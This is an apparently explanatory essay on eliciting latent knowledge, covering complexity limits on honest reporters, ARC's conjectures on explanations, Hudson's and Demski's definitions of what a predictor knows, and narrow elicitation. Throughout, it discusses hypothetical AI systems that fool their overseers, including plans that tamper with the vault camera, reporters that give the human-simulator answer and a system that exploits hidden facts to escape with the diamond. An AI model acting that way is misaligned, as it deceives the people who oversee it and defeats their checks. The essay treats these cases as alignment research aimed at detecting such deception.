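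Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to think that different minds often arrive at similar concepts even when nothing guarantees it. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already singled out most of the things a word might mean. People can interpret many structures in neural networks, and researchers have had some success merging separately trained networks. If concepts usually converge, the translation between two models will often be short. This evidence is about what is likely for people and existing models, whereas Christiano's limit has to hold for any predictor that training might produce.

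### Long descriptions and short running times

Christiano's limit seems to conflict with the 2021 account, in which Christiano and colleagues describe the worst cases for ELK as those where identifying human concepts takes more complexity than the predictor has. They also write that the reporter typically seems to be much less complex than the predictor. Together, these remarks suggest that the limit usually holds but can fail in the worst case, which ARC wants to solve.

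The conflict becomes much smaller if the limit is on running time and the worst cases involve description length. Suppose the predictor's rules take 200 bits to write down, and the predictor applies them repeatedly to compute ten trillion variables. Suppose the reporter can answer a question by reading five of these variables. The following figures ignore the short code that combines the five values.

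| | Predictor | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 200 bits | About 220 bits, to name five variables |
| Running time | At least ten trillion steps | Five readings |

The reporter has a longer description than the predictor, yet its running time is negligible by comparison.

The Game of Life is similar. The direct translator's table can be much longer than the laws, but to answer a question the translator only has to compare a pattern with cells the predictor has already computed. The translator can therefore be slower than the human simulator and still be fast relative to the predictor.

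Christiano and colleagues note that a very large predictor can have a short description only if it reuses the same parameters many times. Without such reuse, a predictor with more variables also has a longer description, so pointing to some of its variables adds relatively little length. They also doubt that a realistic predictor could be as short as the laws it uses. A predictor of rooms containing people must encode which initial arrangements of atoms are likely, and this includes all its information about human psychology. They still don't think this removes the problem, though they don't consider the question completely settled.

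They also suggest that the two descriptions may overlap. Someone who already has the human model can learn a good deal about the predictor from a translation. For example, if people know that unsupported objects fall, and the translation shows which variables record an object's height, they can infer much of how those variables behave. The reporter's parameters could therefore do "double duty", so that the predictor and the honest reporter together take few more parameters than the predictor alone. This saving disappears when the predictor is very simple, because its description is already short. A relative limit on description length is therefore least secure for predictors that apply a few rules many times.

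Christiano did not say which measure of complexity he meant. He wrote "computational complexity", which normally refers to running time or other computing resources, but he also hoped that learning the predictor and reporter together would take few resources. ARC's requirement is about computation, so a reporter with a longer description than its predictor can still be acceptable. The reporter's length still matters because a longer program is usually harder to find.

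### The cost of finding an explanation

Christiano and colleagues already had an informal reason to hope that finding a translation might take less work than finding the predictor. They imagine aliens giving people the code of a simulation that contains our universe, with enough computing power to run it. Discovering the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once people could watch the code produce familiar scenes, they might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. This makes it seem possible that finding a translation would take a modest amount of work, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding the match or for recognising that it is correct.

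ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* approaches the question through explanations of a model's behaviour. Its example is a diamond that, if present at one moment, will probably still be there at the next. ARC doesn't expect a proof that a predictor reproduces this pattern, but thinks it should be possible to explain the pattern in a weaker sense. Developers could then ask whether a particular forecast shows a diamond for the usual reason, since a forecast that shows one because of tampering should have a different explanation. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and was trying to develop one from arguments that make a conclusion plausible but can be overturned by new information.

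In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposed a limit on the computation needed to find these explanations. In the simplest version, an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. For example, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, might associate "happy" with "smile", and the hope is that explaining this would take at most 175 billion parameters. No person could follow such an explanation, but a computer might find it while training the model. If training worked by trying every possible model, trying every possible explanation would take no longer. If training improved the model through small changes, the explanation would have to change no more than the model at each step.

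The Game of Life is a counterexample to this version too. ARC estimates that the rules take perhaps 200 bits to specify, while a particular correlation might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. At one bit per cell, searching every possible pattern would take 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) times as long as searching every set of 200-bit rules.

ARC responds by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders can explain a strong correlation only if they appear often enough in the simulated world. Suppose the model starts with a random grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, each alive with probability one half. A particular glider in an otherwise empty block of five by five cells appears about once in every 2²⁵ (33.5 million) places. The starting grid should contain about three of them, and a search could find one with about as much computation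 as simulating a few steps. A specified pattern of 250 cells would almost never appear by chance. If it appears because the rules build it from simpler patterns, the simulation already includes the computation that produces it.

ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation is no more complex than finding and running the model. This is the same kind of claim as Christiano's limit on the reporter, but it explicitly includes the resources used in the search. It also allows an explanation to be longer than the model if the model does enough computation when it runs. ARC considered the conjecture plausible because it had found no clear counterexample, though it had no strong argument that the conjecture held in the worst case.

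In a related conjecture, ARC asks whether developers can always efficiently find a program that distinguishes plans that keep people safe from plans that tamper with the sensors, given a predictor that forecasts both in detail. If they can't, the limit on translation would fail, and even perfect labels for every situation would not enable them to train a reporter. But ARC thinks it would then be wrong to speak of "eliciting" knowledge, because in an important sense the model would not know that it was tampering.

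Prime numbers provide a small test of this conjecture. The Fermat test checks whether *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, for a chosen number *a*. A prime *n* passes for every *a* that it does not divide. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every *a* that shares no factor with it. Primes and composites like 561 thus pass for different reasons. Mathematicians have efficient tests that distinguish them, but ARC wants to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn a test that composites like 561 pass into one that reliably rejects them.

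ARC researchers have since described limiting the search for explanations to a fixed amount of computation and scoring explanations by how much of what matters they cover. The limit keeps the search feasible, but it can't ensure that the explanation found will be specific enough to expose tampering.

More recently, ARC developed an algorithm for a simpler task. It uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. ARC's algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation, which shows that understanding a network's structure can sometimes be more efficient than running it repeatedly. However, this accuracy is an average over possible settings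 of the weights, so the algorithm could still be less accurate for an individual trained network. An average output is also much easier to specify than the reason a forecast shows a diamond.

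## Is a reporter limited to the predictor's information still useful?

Christiano's proposed limit on the honest reporter depends on which facts count as the predictor's knowledge. In July 2022 Rubi Hudson, writing for the SERI MATS research training programme, argued that a reporter restricted to the information the predictor holds may be useless, because many of the questions that matter require further calculation. But if the reporter is allowed to do that calculation, Hudson argued, nothing limits how complex it becomes.

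### The diamond and the walls

Hudson's example is a predictor that represents where the diamond and the vault's boundaries are, but not whether the diamond is in the vault. If the vault is a simple box, the predictor needs to store nine numbers: the diamond's three coordinates, and the lowest and highest value of each coordinate inside the box. If the diamond is at (4, 7, 1) and the box runs from 0 to 10 metres in each direction, the reporter has to check that 4 is at least 0 and at most 10, then do the same for 7 and 1. The diamond is inside only if all six comparisons succeed.

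Making six comparisons is trivial, but answering other questions about the same stored facts takes much more work. The figures below assume that the reporter checks every possibility.

| Question | What the reporter checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault now? | Three coordinates, two walls each | 6 |
| Will it be there at every second of the next hour? | The same for 3,600 moments | 21,600 |
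| Will any two of 1,000 objects touch at any of those moments? | Every pair at every moment | About 1.8 billion |
| Do some of the vault's 60 gold bars weigh exactly 100 kilograms together? | Every selection of bars | About 1.15 billion billion |

A better program would answer some of these questions with far fewer checks. But complexity theory shows that, for any reasonable limit on running time, some questions can be answered only by programs that exceed it. The number of possible questions is also unlimited.

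Hudson describes the reporter as adding its own questions and answers to those that the predictor's state already settles. Some of the added questions combine the predictor's facts, as the question about the walls does. Others, such as whether 83 is prime, need no facts about the world. The reporter could also work out things that the predictor doesn't represent, including how a person would answer a given question. A reporter that can work out a person's answers could give the human simulator's answers, so letting the reporter calculate allows dishonest reporters as well as more useful honest ones.

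The reporter needs unlimited complexity only if it must answer anything people might ask. A finite program is enough for any single question that a program can answer, and for any fixed list of such questions. Hudson accepts that a short list might be enough for the SmartVault, whose owner mainly wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault.

The seriousness of the dilemma also depends on what counts as the predictor's information. This could be the facts the predictor's state represents explicitly, everything that state determines, or only the facts the predictor uses to improve its forecasts.

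### Only explicit representations

An explicitly represented fact is one that the reporter can read from the state with almost no further computation. Restricting the reporter to these facts gives the tightest limit on its complexity, because it only has to match each question to the right variable. If there are ten trillion variables, naming one takes about 44 bits, so a reporter for 10,000 questions needs about 440,000 bits to name the variables, plus whatever it needs to interpret people's words.

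Such a reporter cannot report whether the diamond is in the vault, because the answer isn't among the nine numbers. If a second predictor made identical forecasts but also stored a variable for "inside the vault", its reporter could read the answer from that variable. The answers a reporter can give the owner therefore depend on which intermediate results the predictor happens to store, even if those results don't affect the forecast. Developers could allow the reporter six comparisons, but they would then have to explain why it isn't allowed 21,600.

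The restriction also doesn't guarantee honesty. If the predictor explicitly represents what a guard watching the camera will believe, training could produce a very simple reporter that just reports that belief, and its answers will be wrong whenever a plan fools the guard.

### Everything that the state determines

At the other extreme, the reporter could be free to give any answer that follows from the predictor's state, however long it takes to work out. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, describes what this restriction does. Write *X* for the fact in question, *S* for the predictor's state and *R* for the reporter's answer. The reporter sees only the state, so its answer can depend on the fact only through the state. In that case,

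*I*(*X*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *S*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a theft is as likely as not, so the owner starts with one bit of uncertainty, and that someone who could interpret the state perfectly would always end up 90% sure that there was a theft or 90% sure that there wasn't. They would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the theft. No reporter's answers can carry more than that, however large the reporter is. The reporter may contain general facts from its training, but those were fixed before this theft and add no further information about it.

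The inequality limits information but not computation. The encryption method RSA illustrates the difference. It relies on a public number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. For a small modulus such as 3,233, anyone can find the primes, 53 and 61, by trial and error. A 2,048-bit modulus has more than 600 digits, and no known method could factor it in a practical time on existing computers. Yet the modulus completely determines its factors, so someone who has it has no uncertainty about them in the theorem's sense. If a predictor's state included the modulus, perhaps because a monitor in the vault displayed it, this reading would count the factors among the predictor's information.

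A program that tries every possible divisor takes only a few lines, so its description length doesn't show how long it can take to run. For other questions, the description itself can be too long. A state with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. A reporter that had to list the right answer for each value would need that many bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so knowing that its size is finite doesn't help anyone train it.

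Demski considered a similarly generous definition, under which the reporter must infer everything it can from the predictor's activity. For example, if the predictor represents the positions of a row of dominoes, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never computes this. Demski saw no danger in a reporter that reveals more than the predictor knows, but he thought the definition made the task intractable.

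This reading also fails to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, since both compute their answers from the predictor's state and so satisfy the inequality. The predictor computes its state from the earlier video and the planned actions, so by the same theorem the state can't contain more information about the theft than those inputs do. The owner has the same inputs but lacks the general knowledge in the predictor's parameters and the computation that turns the inputs into a model of the scene. If people "knew" everything that their data determined, the owner would already know as much about the theft as the predictor, and there would be no latent knowledge to elicit.

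### Only what improves the forecast

Christiano's own criterion, that the predictor must use a fact to get a lower loss, lies between these extremes. Christiano and colleagues give a longer list of signs that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the two answers are very different.
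- That thing has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about it, including in hypothetical cases.
- The best possible output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks it, and the model gets a lower loss because of this.
- In the case at hand, the same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would get if the other answer were true.

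This reading handles the walls better than a restriction to explicit representations. Whether the diamond is inside the vault affects what the camera shows, so it can count as known even if no single variable records it. The factors of the modulus don't count, because factoring the modulus doesn't help a predictor that only has to forecast a number on a monitor. Christiano's proposed limit on the reporter's complexity relies on this criterion.

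Hudson objects that the criterion leaves out the facts that ELK is meant to reveal. Suppose a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The camera will then show a diamond whatever happens behind the screen, so nothing behind it affects the loss. By this criterion, the predictor doesn't know that the thief took the diamond, even if its state represents the thief walking away with it. Developers could count every represented fact as knowledge, whether or not the forecast uses it, but Hudson argues that the complexity could then be unlimited again.

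Hudson also worries that the criterion could be too broad, because a predictor can lower its loss by using heuristics and assumptions. For example, it might forecast an empty pedestal more often on nights with no guard, even if it doesn't represent any theft. The longer list partly addresses this by requiring a feature that reliably tracks the theft, but it sets no threshold for reliability.

### What the predictor must track behind the screen

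The screen itself does affect the forecast, so the predictor's inferences must reflect the tampering, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Most ways of taking the diamond leave an empty pedestal on the video, and to forecast accurately, the predictor has to distinguish these from the few that produce a picture of a diamond. So even if the reporter can't identify where the diamond is, it should be able to report that the camera isn't showing the room.

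The theft may also affect the forecast if the screen might later rip, but how much this matters depends on how likely a rip is. Suppose the screen has a 1% chance of ripping during the forecast, and a predictor that ignored the theft would give equal odds to an empty and an occupied pedestal behind it. Under a standard loss for probabilistic forecasts, tracking the theft would reduce the loss by one bit when the screen rips, or by 0.01 bits on average. If the chance of ripping were one in a million, the average reduction would be a millionth of a bit, and gradient descent would push the predictor only very weakly towards tracking the theft.

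The predictor might track the diamond behind the screen anyway, because objects often pass behind pillars and reappear, so learning to track hidden objects generally lowers the loss. The feature that tracks the diamond would then pass the test of general usefulness but fail the last test on the list, because in this case the forecast would be equally good wherever the diamond was. The tests aren't necessary conditions, so failing one doesn't prove that the predictor is ignorant. Hudson's objection is therefore stronger against a limit on complexity, which needs an exact definition of knowledge, than against using the list to recognise clear cases.

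Christiano and colleagues use a more difficult case, a robber who adapts to the camera, against a proposal to penalise reporters for reading values that the predictor computes late. The reporter chooses which values to read, and the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce them, plus the reporter's own. With a screen that later rips, the penalty favours honesty, because the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator needs the later prediction of whether the person will see the rip.

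But suppose a robber first permanently makes the camera show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. After the camera is changed, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it may still be uncertain. A bad reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will think so. It would then report that the diamond is safe before an honest reporter had enough information to answer.

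The predictor could take a similar shortcut. If it only has to forecast the video, it can stop once it works out that the camera will keep showing a diamond. It might never work out whether the theft takes place, and an honest reporter limited to what the predictor uses couldn't answer that question. But the reporter could still tell the owner about the tampering, which would be enough reason to reject the plan.

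### Narrow elicitation

How much is lost by leaving such questions open depends on what people need the reporter for. The Alignment Research Center described the aim of ELK as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. The reporter has to distinguish the normal explanation of what people see from any other explanation, but it doesn't have to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts.

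Suppose a forecast shows people living safe and healthy lives. In the normal causal story, the AI system met their needs, they carried on as usual, and a working camera recorded them. The same video could have other causes:

- The data might not come from the camera.
- The camera might be pointing at a moving picture.
- The figures on the video might be automata or actors.
- The people might be real but have tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

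The reporter doesn't have to say which of these happened or how. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the picture arose by chance, as long as the reporter didn't give the normal explanation.

They illustrate the difference with a chair that looks the same at 7:06 pm as it did at 7:05. An AI system might represent the chair as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting object among them. It should still say that this is the same chair, because the ordinary persistence of chairs explains why it looks the same. If someone had swapped the chair for a matching one, it would look the same because they chose a good match, and saying it was the same chair would be plainly wrong. That answer would also be plainly wrong if they had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though philosophers might argue about whether the result was the same chair.

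Whether an explanation is abnormal depends on what people can already explain. In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". People have no explanation for this beyond chance, so a narrow reporter may call it random even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced the choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people assume he remembered it. If a machine had replaced that part of his brain and produced the answer, the reporter must not say he learned it at school.

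Narrow elicitation helps little if the reporter is limited to what the predictor explicitly represents, because whether the normal story holds is a conclusion from many facts, and the predictor may not store it. It helps much more if the reporter is limited to the information the predictor uses. Christiano and colleagues observe that an abnormal situation usually looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. For example, a moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their usual business only if somebody designed it to. To predict accurately that the scene will look normal, the predictor has to take that work into account, so it probably uses the fact that the reporter needs.

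A reporter that can detect tampering but not theft would still sometimes fail. Suppose a robber will cover the camera whatever the SmartVault does, and only one of ten possible plans keeps the diamond safe. The reporter gives the same warning for all ten, so the owner can't tell which plan to choose. Narrow elicitation also doesn't solve the translation problem, because the reporter must still identify which of the predictor's variables represent diamonds, cameras and people.

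### Whether narrow answers are enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. People could look at what would happen to them over the next 24 hours, use the reporter to check that they would really be fed and unharmed, and choose which future version of themselves they would most trust to make the next decision. That version would choose a successor in the same way. After many such steps, wiser people could judge long-term outcomes that nobody can evaluate today. The plan assumes that an AI system can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them, and that people are willing to wait before settling larger questions.

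Most of these daily checks would involve clear cases. If it became doubtful whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong. But a harmful influence can pass every check. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by an adversary who wants more paperclips, and five years later decides to devote their life to making them. The viewer never notices anything wrong, and a narrow reporter may treat the advertisement's effect as chance, because the viewer has no concept that would explain it.

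Their suggested defence doesn't require the reporter to detect the manipulation. The viewer could have watched many other advertisements and would have had no strong preference among them beforehand. In nearly all of those alternative futures, the viewer would dislike the paperclip plan, so the AI system should give little weight to the one future in which they support it. To do this, the system has to answer questions about what would have happened if other people, including adversaries, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether developers could get these answers even with a solution to narrow ELK.

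The comparison can also go wrong without an adversary. People might slowly lose their ability to reason in most possible mixtures of air but not in the air they normally breathe. The future with normal air would then look like the exception, and the system could wrongly discount it. Christiano and colleagues would deal with this by favouring conditions similar to those people have adapted to, which again requires judgements that a narrow reporter does not supply. A reporter limited to what the predictor uses could therefore catch a fake picture of a diamond, but the wider plan needs more from the AI system than that reporter's answers.

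### Murky cases and expensive questions

In his reply to Demski, Christiano said he knew of no case of ELK that seemed impossible. He warned that arguments for impossibility very often rely on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows the answer. ARC's counterexamples avoid this problem because the predictor in them obviously knows that the diamond is gone. But someone who claims that no method could work has to show that the predictor knew the answer.

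The theft behind an intact screen is unclear in this way, especially if the predictor never works out whether it happens. The question about the walls is clear, because hardly anyone would deny that a predictor with those nine numbers knows whether the diamond is inside. But answering it takes only six comparisons, which would fit within any limit on complexity. Factoring a large RSA modulus would exceed any practical limit, but it would be strange to say that a predictor knows the factors just because it represents the modulus. Hudson's dilemma rules out a useful reporter only if there are important questions whose answers the predictor clearly knows but the reporter can give only after an enormous calculation.

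When a diamond could be in any of a trillion grid positions, the predictor seems to know where it is, yet the reporter may have to read every position to find it. However, the predictor needed at least one step to fill in each position, so the search may take no more steps than the predictor has already taken. That could still be more computation than ARC wants to use, but it has a limit. If answering a question took vastly more computation than running the predictor, it would be harder to say that the predictor already knew the answer. This suggests defining knowledge by how much computation it takes to reach an answer.

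## Can a limit on computing cost define what the predictor knows?

Developers could let the reporter calculate, but only up to a fixed amount of computation. In March 2022 Demski proposed a definition of this kind, under which the predictor knows a fact if some program can derive it from the predictor's computation with little extra computation. The limit should then allow the six comparisons that show the diamond is inside the vault, but not the decryption of a message without its key.

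The idea behind the proposal is that someone knows a fact if a version of them that differs by only a little computation could report it. Demski imagines owning a book about an unusually fast sorting method. If someone asks him to speed up some software, he can look up the method and use it, so for practical purposes he knows it. If the book were encrypted and he had no key, it would hold the same information, but he couldn't use it and would have to try something else.

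### L-knowledge

Demski's definition concerns a yes-or-no fact *X*, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. It uses a program that reads the predictor's execution trace, which is the record of everything the predictor computed in a particular situation. The program has two outputs:

- a flag, which is "true" if the program can decide *X* in this situation;
- an answer, which gives the value of *X* if the flag is "true".

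Let *K* be the program's length and *T* the time it takes to run. In a given situation, *X* is **L-known** if there is a program whose flag is "true" and for which

*K* + log *T* < *L*.

The definition extends easily to facts with more than two possible values. With logarithms to base 2 and length in bits, doubling the running time adds as much to *L* as making the program one bit longer. Trying every program of *K* bits for *T* steps each would take about 2ᴷ × *T* steps, and the logarithm of that number is *K* + log₂ *T*. So *L* is roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find the program by blind search. Computer scientists call the lowest value of *K* + log₂ *T* for a task its Levin complexity.

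The flag lets Demski's programs decline to answer, but they must be right whenever they do answer. This avoids two bad definitions. If a program had to answer correctly in every situation, a single undecidable situation would mean that the predictor never knew *X*. The predictor would know everything if a program only had to be right in the situation at hand, because either "always output yes" or "always output no" is right and both programs are tiny.

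### Memorised situations and near misses

Demski saw that his definition might still be too easy to satisfy. A program can recognise one particular situation, give the right answer there and decline to answer everywhere else. So each situation has some value of *L* above which every fact is L-known.

He thought that counting too much as knowledge was acceptable for safety. If real knowledge always implies L-knowledge, a reporter that reveals all L-knowledge gives people at least as much information as the direct translator would. But the loophole could make such a reporter impossible to build. The predictor computes its trace from the earlier video and the planned actions, so a program can recognise a situation by storing those inputs. Suppose they compress to 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. A program of about that length can then give the correct answer to any yes-or-no question about the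 situation, even one about what the robber had for breakfast, because it only has to output a fixed "yes" or "no" when it recognises the inputs. If the direct translator needs a million bits, any *L* high enough to include its answers also includes the answers to all these questions.

Demski also worried that the definition could exclude real knowledge. A program that is right 95% of the time doesn't qualify, because over infinitely many situations it is wrong infinitely often. He mentioned a relaxed version that would require only a stated percentage of correct answers, but he did not develop it. Excluding such programs is a serious problem because an honest answer only has to match the predictor's belief, which is sometimes false. If the predictor is wrong about the diamond in 5% of situations and nothing in its trace distinguishes those situations, no program can turn its belief into L-knowledge.

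### Knowledge used in planning

Another of Demski's doubts concerns facts that an AI system uses to make plans. He distinguishes two kinds of failure:

- In "malign negligence", a burglar fools the sensors and takes the diamond. The system's model of the world includes the theft, but its reward doesn't depend on it, so the system does nothing.
- In "malign use", the system itself exploits facts that people don't know. Demski's example is a system that fools the sensors and launches itself into space with the diamond. The building looks normal from outside, but anyone who goes in finds it empty.

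L-knowledge fits negligence well because it gives a meaning to "could have" when people want to say that the system could have taken the theft into account. The theft is L-known when a version of the system that takes it into account is both fast enough to run and easy enough to find.

Demski worried more about malign use. He defines a system as having planning-knowledge of *X* if it can make plans that importantly rely on *X*, so that it would act differently if *X* were different, presumably to achieve similar ends. He conjectures that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low *L*. If so, a reporter that revealed all L-knowledge for that *L* would reveal every fact that a harmful plan relied on.

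Demski gave no proof of the conjecture, but one argument for it is that a plan that depends on a fact carries information about that fact. If the system cuts one cable when a guard is on duty and another when the guard is away, a short program can infer from the plan whether the guard is on duty. But most plans depend on many facts, and separating one from the rest could take a long program. In the SmartVault, a separate search chooses the plan by comparing many forecasts, so the choice could depend on a fact that no short program can extract from the trace of any one forecast. The conjecture would then have to cover the traces of the whole search.

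### Knowing that one knows

Demski ranks versions of ELK by how much they demand of the reporter. At level 1, the easiest, the reporter only has to reveal what the predictor knows that it knows. L-knowledge is level 2. At level 3, the reporter must infer everything it can from the predictor's activity.

Demski illustrates level 1 with someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions about water correctly, so they know the chemistry in the level 2 sense, but they don't know that they know it. Demski argues that deceiving someone requires knowing that you know the truth, because a deceiver has to be aware that they could have told it. Developers might therefore eliminate deception without solving the harder versions of ELK.

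Level 1 could also limit the computation needed to find the translation. L-knowledge ensures that a suitable program takes fairly little computation to run, but a blind search for a 1,000-bit program might have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. If the predictor already represents the fact that it could give a truthful answer, that representation might lead to the right program. Demski had no formal definition of level 1, and he accepted that it might give weaker safety guarantees.

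The guarantees could be too weak for the SmartVault. Christiano replied that a model's behaviour might depend on an estimate of *X* without the model knowing that it does. The predictor only forecasts a video, and the search only looks for forecasts that people like. Together they can produce a plan that fools the owner, even though neither represents that anyone is being fooled. A reporter that revealed only what the model knows it knows would then have nothing to reveal.

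Level 1 seems more promising for language models, which can answer questions about their own beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how well that belief predicts other responses. Asking the model once for a probability recovers over 90% of this predictive performance in the best models, and considerably less in weak ones. But the inferred belief also comes from the model's responses, so the experiment can't detect a fact that the model represents but never reveals in its responses.

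### Adding up the cost of sub-questions

Hudson used Demski's measure to ask how hard a particular question is to answer. Some questions need no thought, such as 2 × 4 or the capital of Canada. Others, such as 26 × 37, take a little work. Still others are questions that people know how to answer but never could in practice, such as the prime factors of a 2,048-bit RSA modulus. No sharp line separates these cases, and a faster thinker would place them differently. Hudson therefore gave each question an **L-score**, the lowest *L* at which its answer is L-known.

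Hudson drops the flag, considers only questions that have answers, and requires the program to be right in every state. A program that memorises one situation no longer qualifies, but neither does a program that is right 95% of the time.

Suppose a program of length 6 can determine in 8 units of time whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Its score is 6 + log₂ 8 = 6 + 3 = 9. The question's L-score is at most 9, since a shorter or faster program might exist.

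The score also depends on what the agent already knows. Adding up all the prime numbers below 100,000 takes some work, but not for someone who knows the sum of those below 99,999, which is the same because 99,999 isn't prime. Hudson therefore measures every score from **base knowledge**, the answers that an agent can retrieve without calculating. The reporter's base knowledge is the answers it can read directly from the predictor's state. In the vault example, the nine stored numbers are base knowledge, and the L-score covers only the six comparisons.

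Hudson finds an upper limit on the L-score of a harder question by splitting it into sub-questions, then splitting those in turn until only base knowledge is left. Hudson scores each step as if the answers to its sub-questions were already available, and the sum of these scores is the upper limit. This limit is usually higher than the actual L-score, as a case with two steps shows.

| | Length | Time | Score |
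|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 6 | 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Step B | 4 | 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Scores of A and B added | | | 16 |
| A and B as one program | 10 | 16 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

Adding the steps' scores counts a logarithm of running time once for every step, while a single program's score includes only the logarithm of the total time, so the gap widens with more steps. A hundred steps of length 6 and time 8 have scores that add up to 900, but one program containing all of them scores about 610. If the steps all use the same code, the program needs to contain it only once, and its score is much lower still. Hudson only needs an upper limit, so this overcounting doesn't matter. People could choose the sub-questions themselves, and a poor choice would only loosen the limit.

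The method depends on the sub-questions ending in something the reporter can read from the predictor. Hudson assumes that the reporter's base knowledge includes the person's, and allows exceptions if the reporter can work out the missing answers with little computation. An ontology mismatch could make working them out take far more. If the predictor stores only the positions of atoms, the diamond's location isn't base knowledge, and the reporter needs the translation function *T* to find it. Nobody has shown that *T* is short. Splitting a question therefore limits the computation needed to reason from translated facts, but not the computation needed to translate them.

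### One question, a list of questions, or all of them

If the sub-questions end in base knowledge, the method limits how complex an honest reporter must be for that one question, or for any finite list of questions. If each of twenty questions needs a 50,000-bit program, a reporter for all twenty needs at most a million bits, plus a little code to choose the right program.

No such limit covers every question a person could ask, because there is always a harder one. Hudson adds that restricting the reporter to questions below some L-score would help only if the number of such questions were also limited, and leaves open whether it is.

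There are fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than *L* bits, and under Hudson's rule each program can settle only one question, if questions with the same answer in every state count as one. At most 511 questions can therefore have an L-score below 9. For scores below 1,000, however, the bound has 302 digits, so it is useless for training. The reporter would also have to recognise every possible wording of each question.

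Hudson thinks the main question and a few more about edge cases may be enough for the SmartVault. The owner could ask whether the diamond is the original, whether the camera is showing the real room, and whether the answers will be the same tomorrow.

The search looks for any plan whose forecast and answers seem good, so omitting a question could let a bad plan pass. If the list has no question about whether the diamond is the original, for example, a plan that swaps it for a cheaper one can pass. The owner would have to foresee every important way of losing the diamond, and they wanted the reporter's help partly because they can't. A broader question, such as whether the camera shows a diamond for the normal reason, covers many of these cases but is much harder to split into steps that end in base knowledge.

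### A slow program and a long one

Hudson thought the exact formula for L-knowledge mattered little, as long as the score rose with both length and time. Neither Hudson nor Demski tested it on a translator of realistic size. The calculation below does so, using invented program lengths.

A program can factor a 2,048-bit modulus by trial division, trying every possible divisor in turn. The smaller of the two primes is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the program takes at most about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Suppose its code is 1,000 bits long, while an honest translator is a million bits long and answers each question in about a billion (2³⁰) steps, which takes a modern computer about a second.

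| Program | Length | Steps | *K* + log₂ *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 1,000 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2,024 |
| Honest translator | 1,000,000 | 2³⁰ | 1,000,030 |

By this measure, the predictor knows the factors of a modulus in its state far better than it knows whether someone stole the diamond. Any *L* high enough to include the translator's answers also includes answers that no machine could ever compute.

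The formula even fails on the encrypted book. If the key has 256 bits, trying every key multiplies the running time by at most 2²⁵⁶, which adds at most 256 to the score. A program with the key written into it is about 256 bits longer and runs quickly. The encrypted book therefore scores only slightly higher than the readable one, although Demski wanted his definition to separate them.

The cause is the exchange rate between length and time. A blind search through all programs of a million bits would take far longer than trial division, but developers find large programs by gradient descent, for which a million bits is very little. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on data that included random sequences, which a model can only memorise. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.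 A million bits would then fit in about 280,000 parameters, and a predictor with a trillion parameters would have room for more than three million translators of that size.

Separate limits on time and length would avoid the problem. Developers could, for example, allow the reporter 1% of the predictor's running time and 1% of its parameters. If the predictor takes ten trillion steps, the reporter's time limit is 100 billion steps, well above the billion the translator needs and far below what trial division needs. These limits match ARC's requirement that honest answers should add only a little to the computing resources the predictor uses.

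### Usable information

A related approach fixes the set of programs that a reader may use and measures how well the best of them predicts the fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call the permitted set a predictive family and write it *V*. Each member of the family takes some input and gives a probability for every possible answer. For a predictor's state *S* and a fact *Y*, they define

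*I*ᵥ(*S* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *S*).

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *S*) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any member of *V* achieves given the state, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average loss without it. The usable information is *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *S*). It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that members of *V* be able to ignore their input. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

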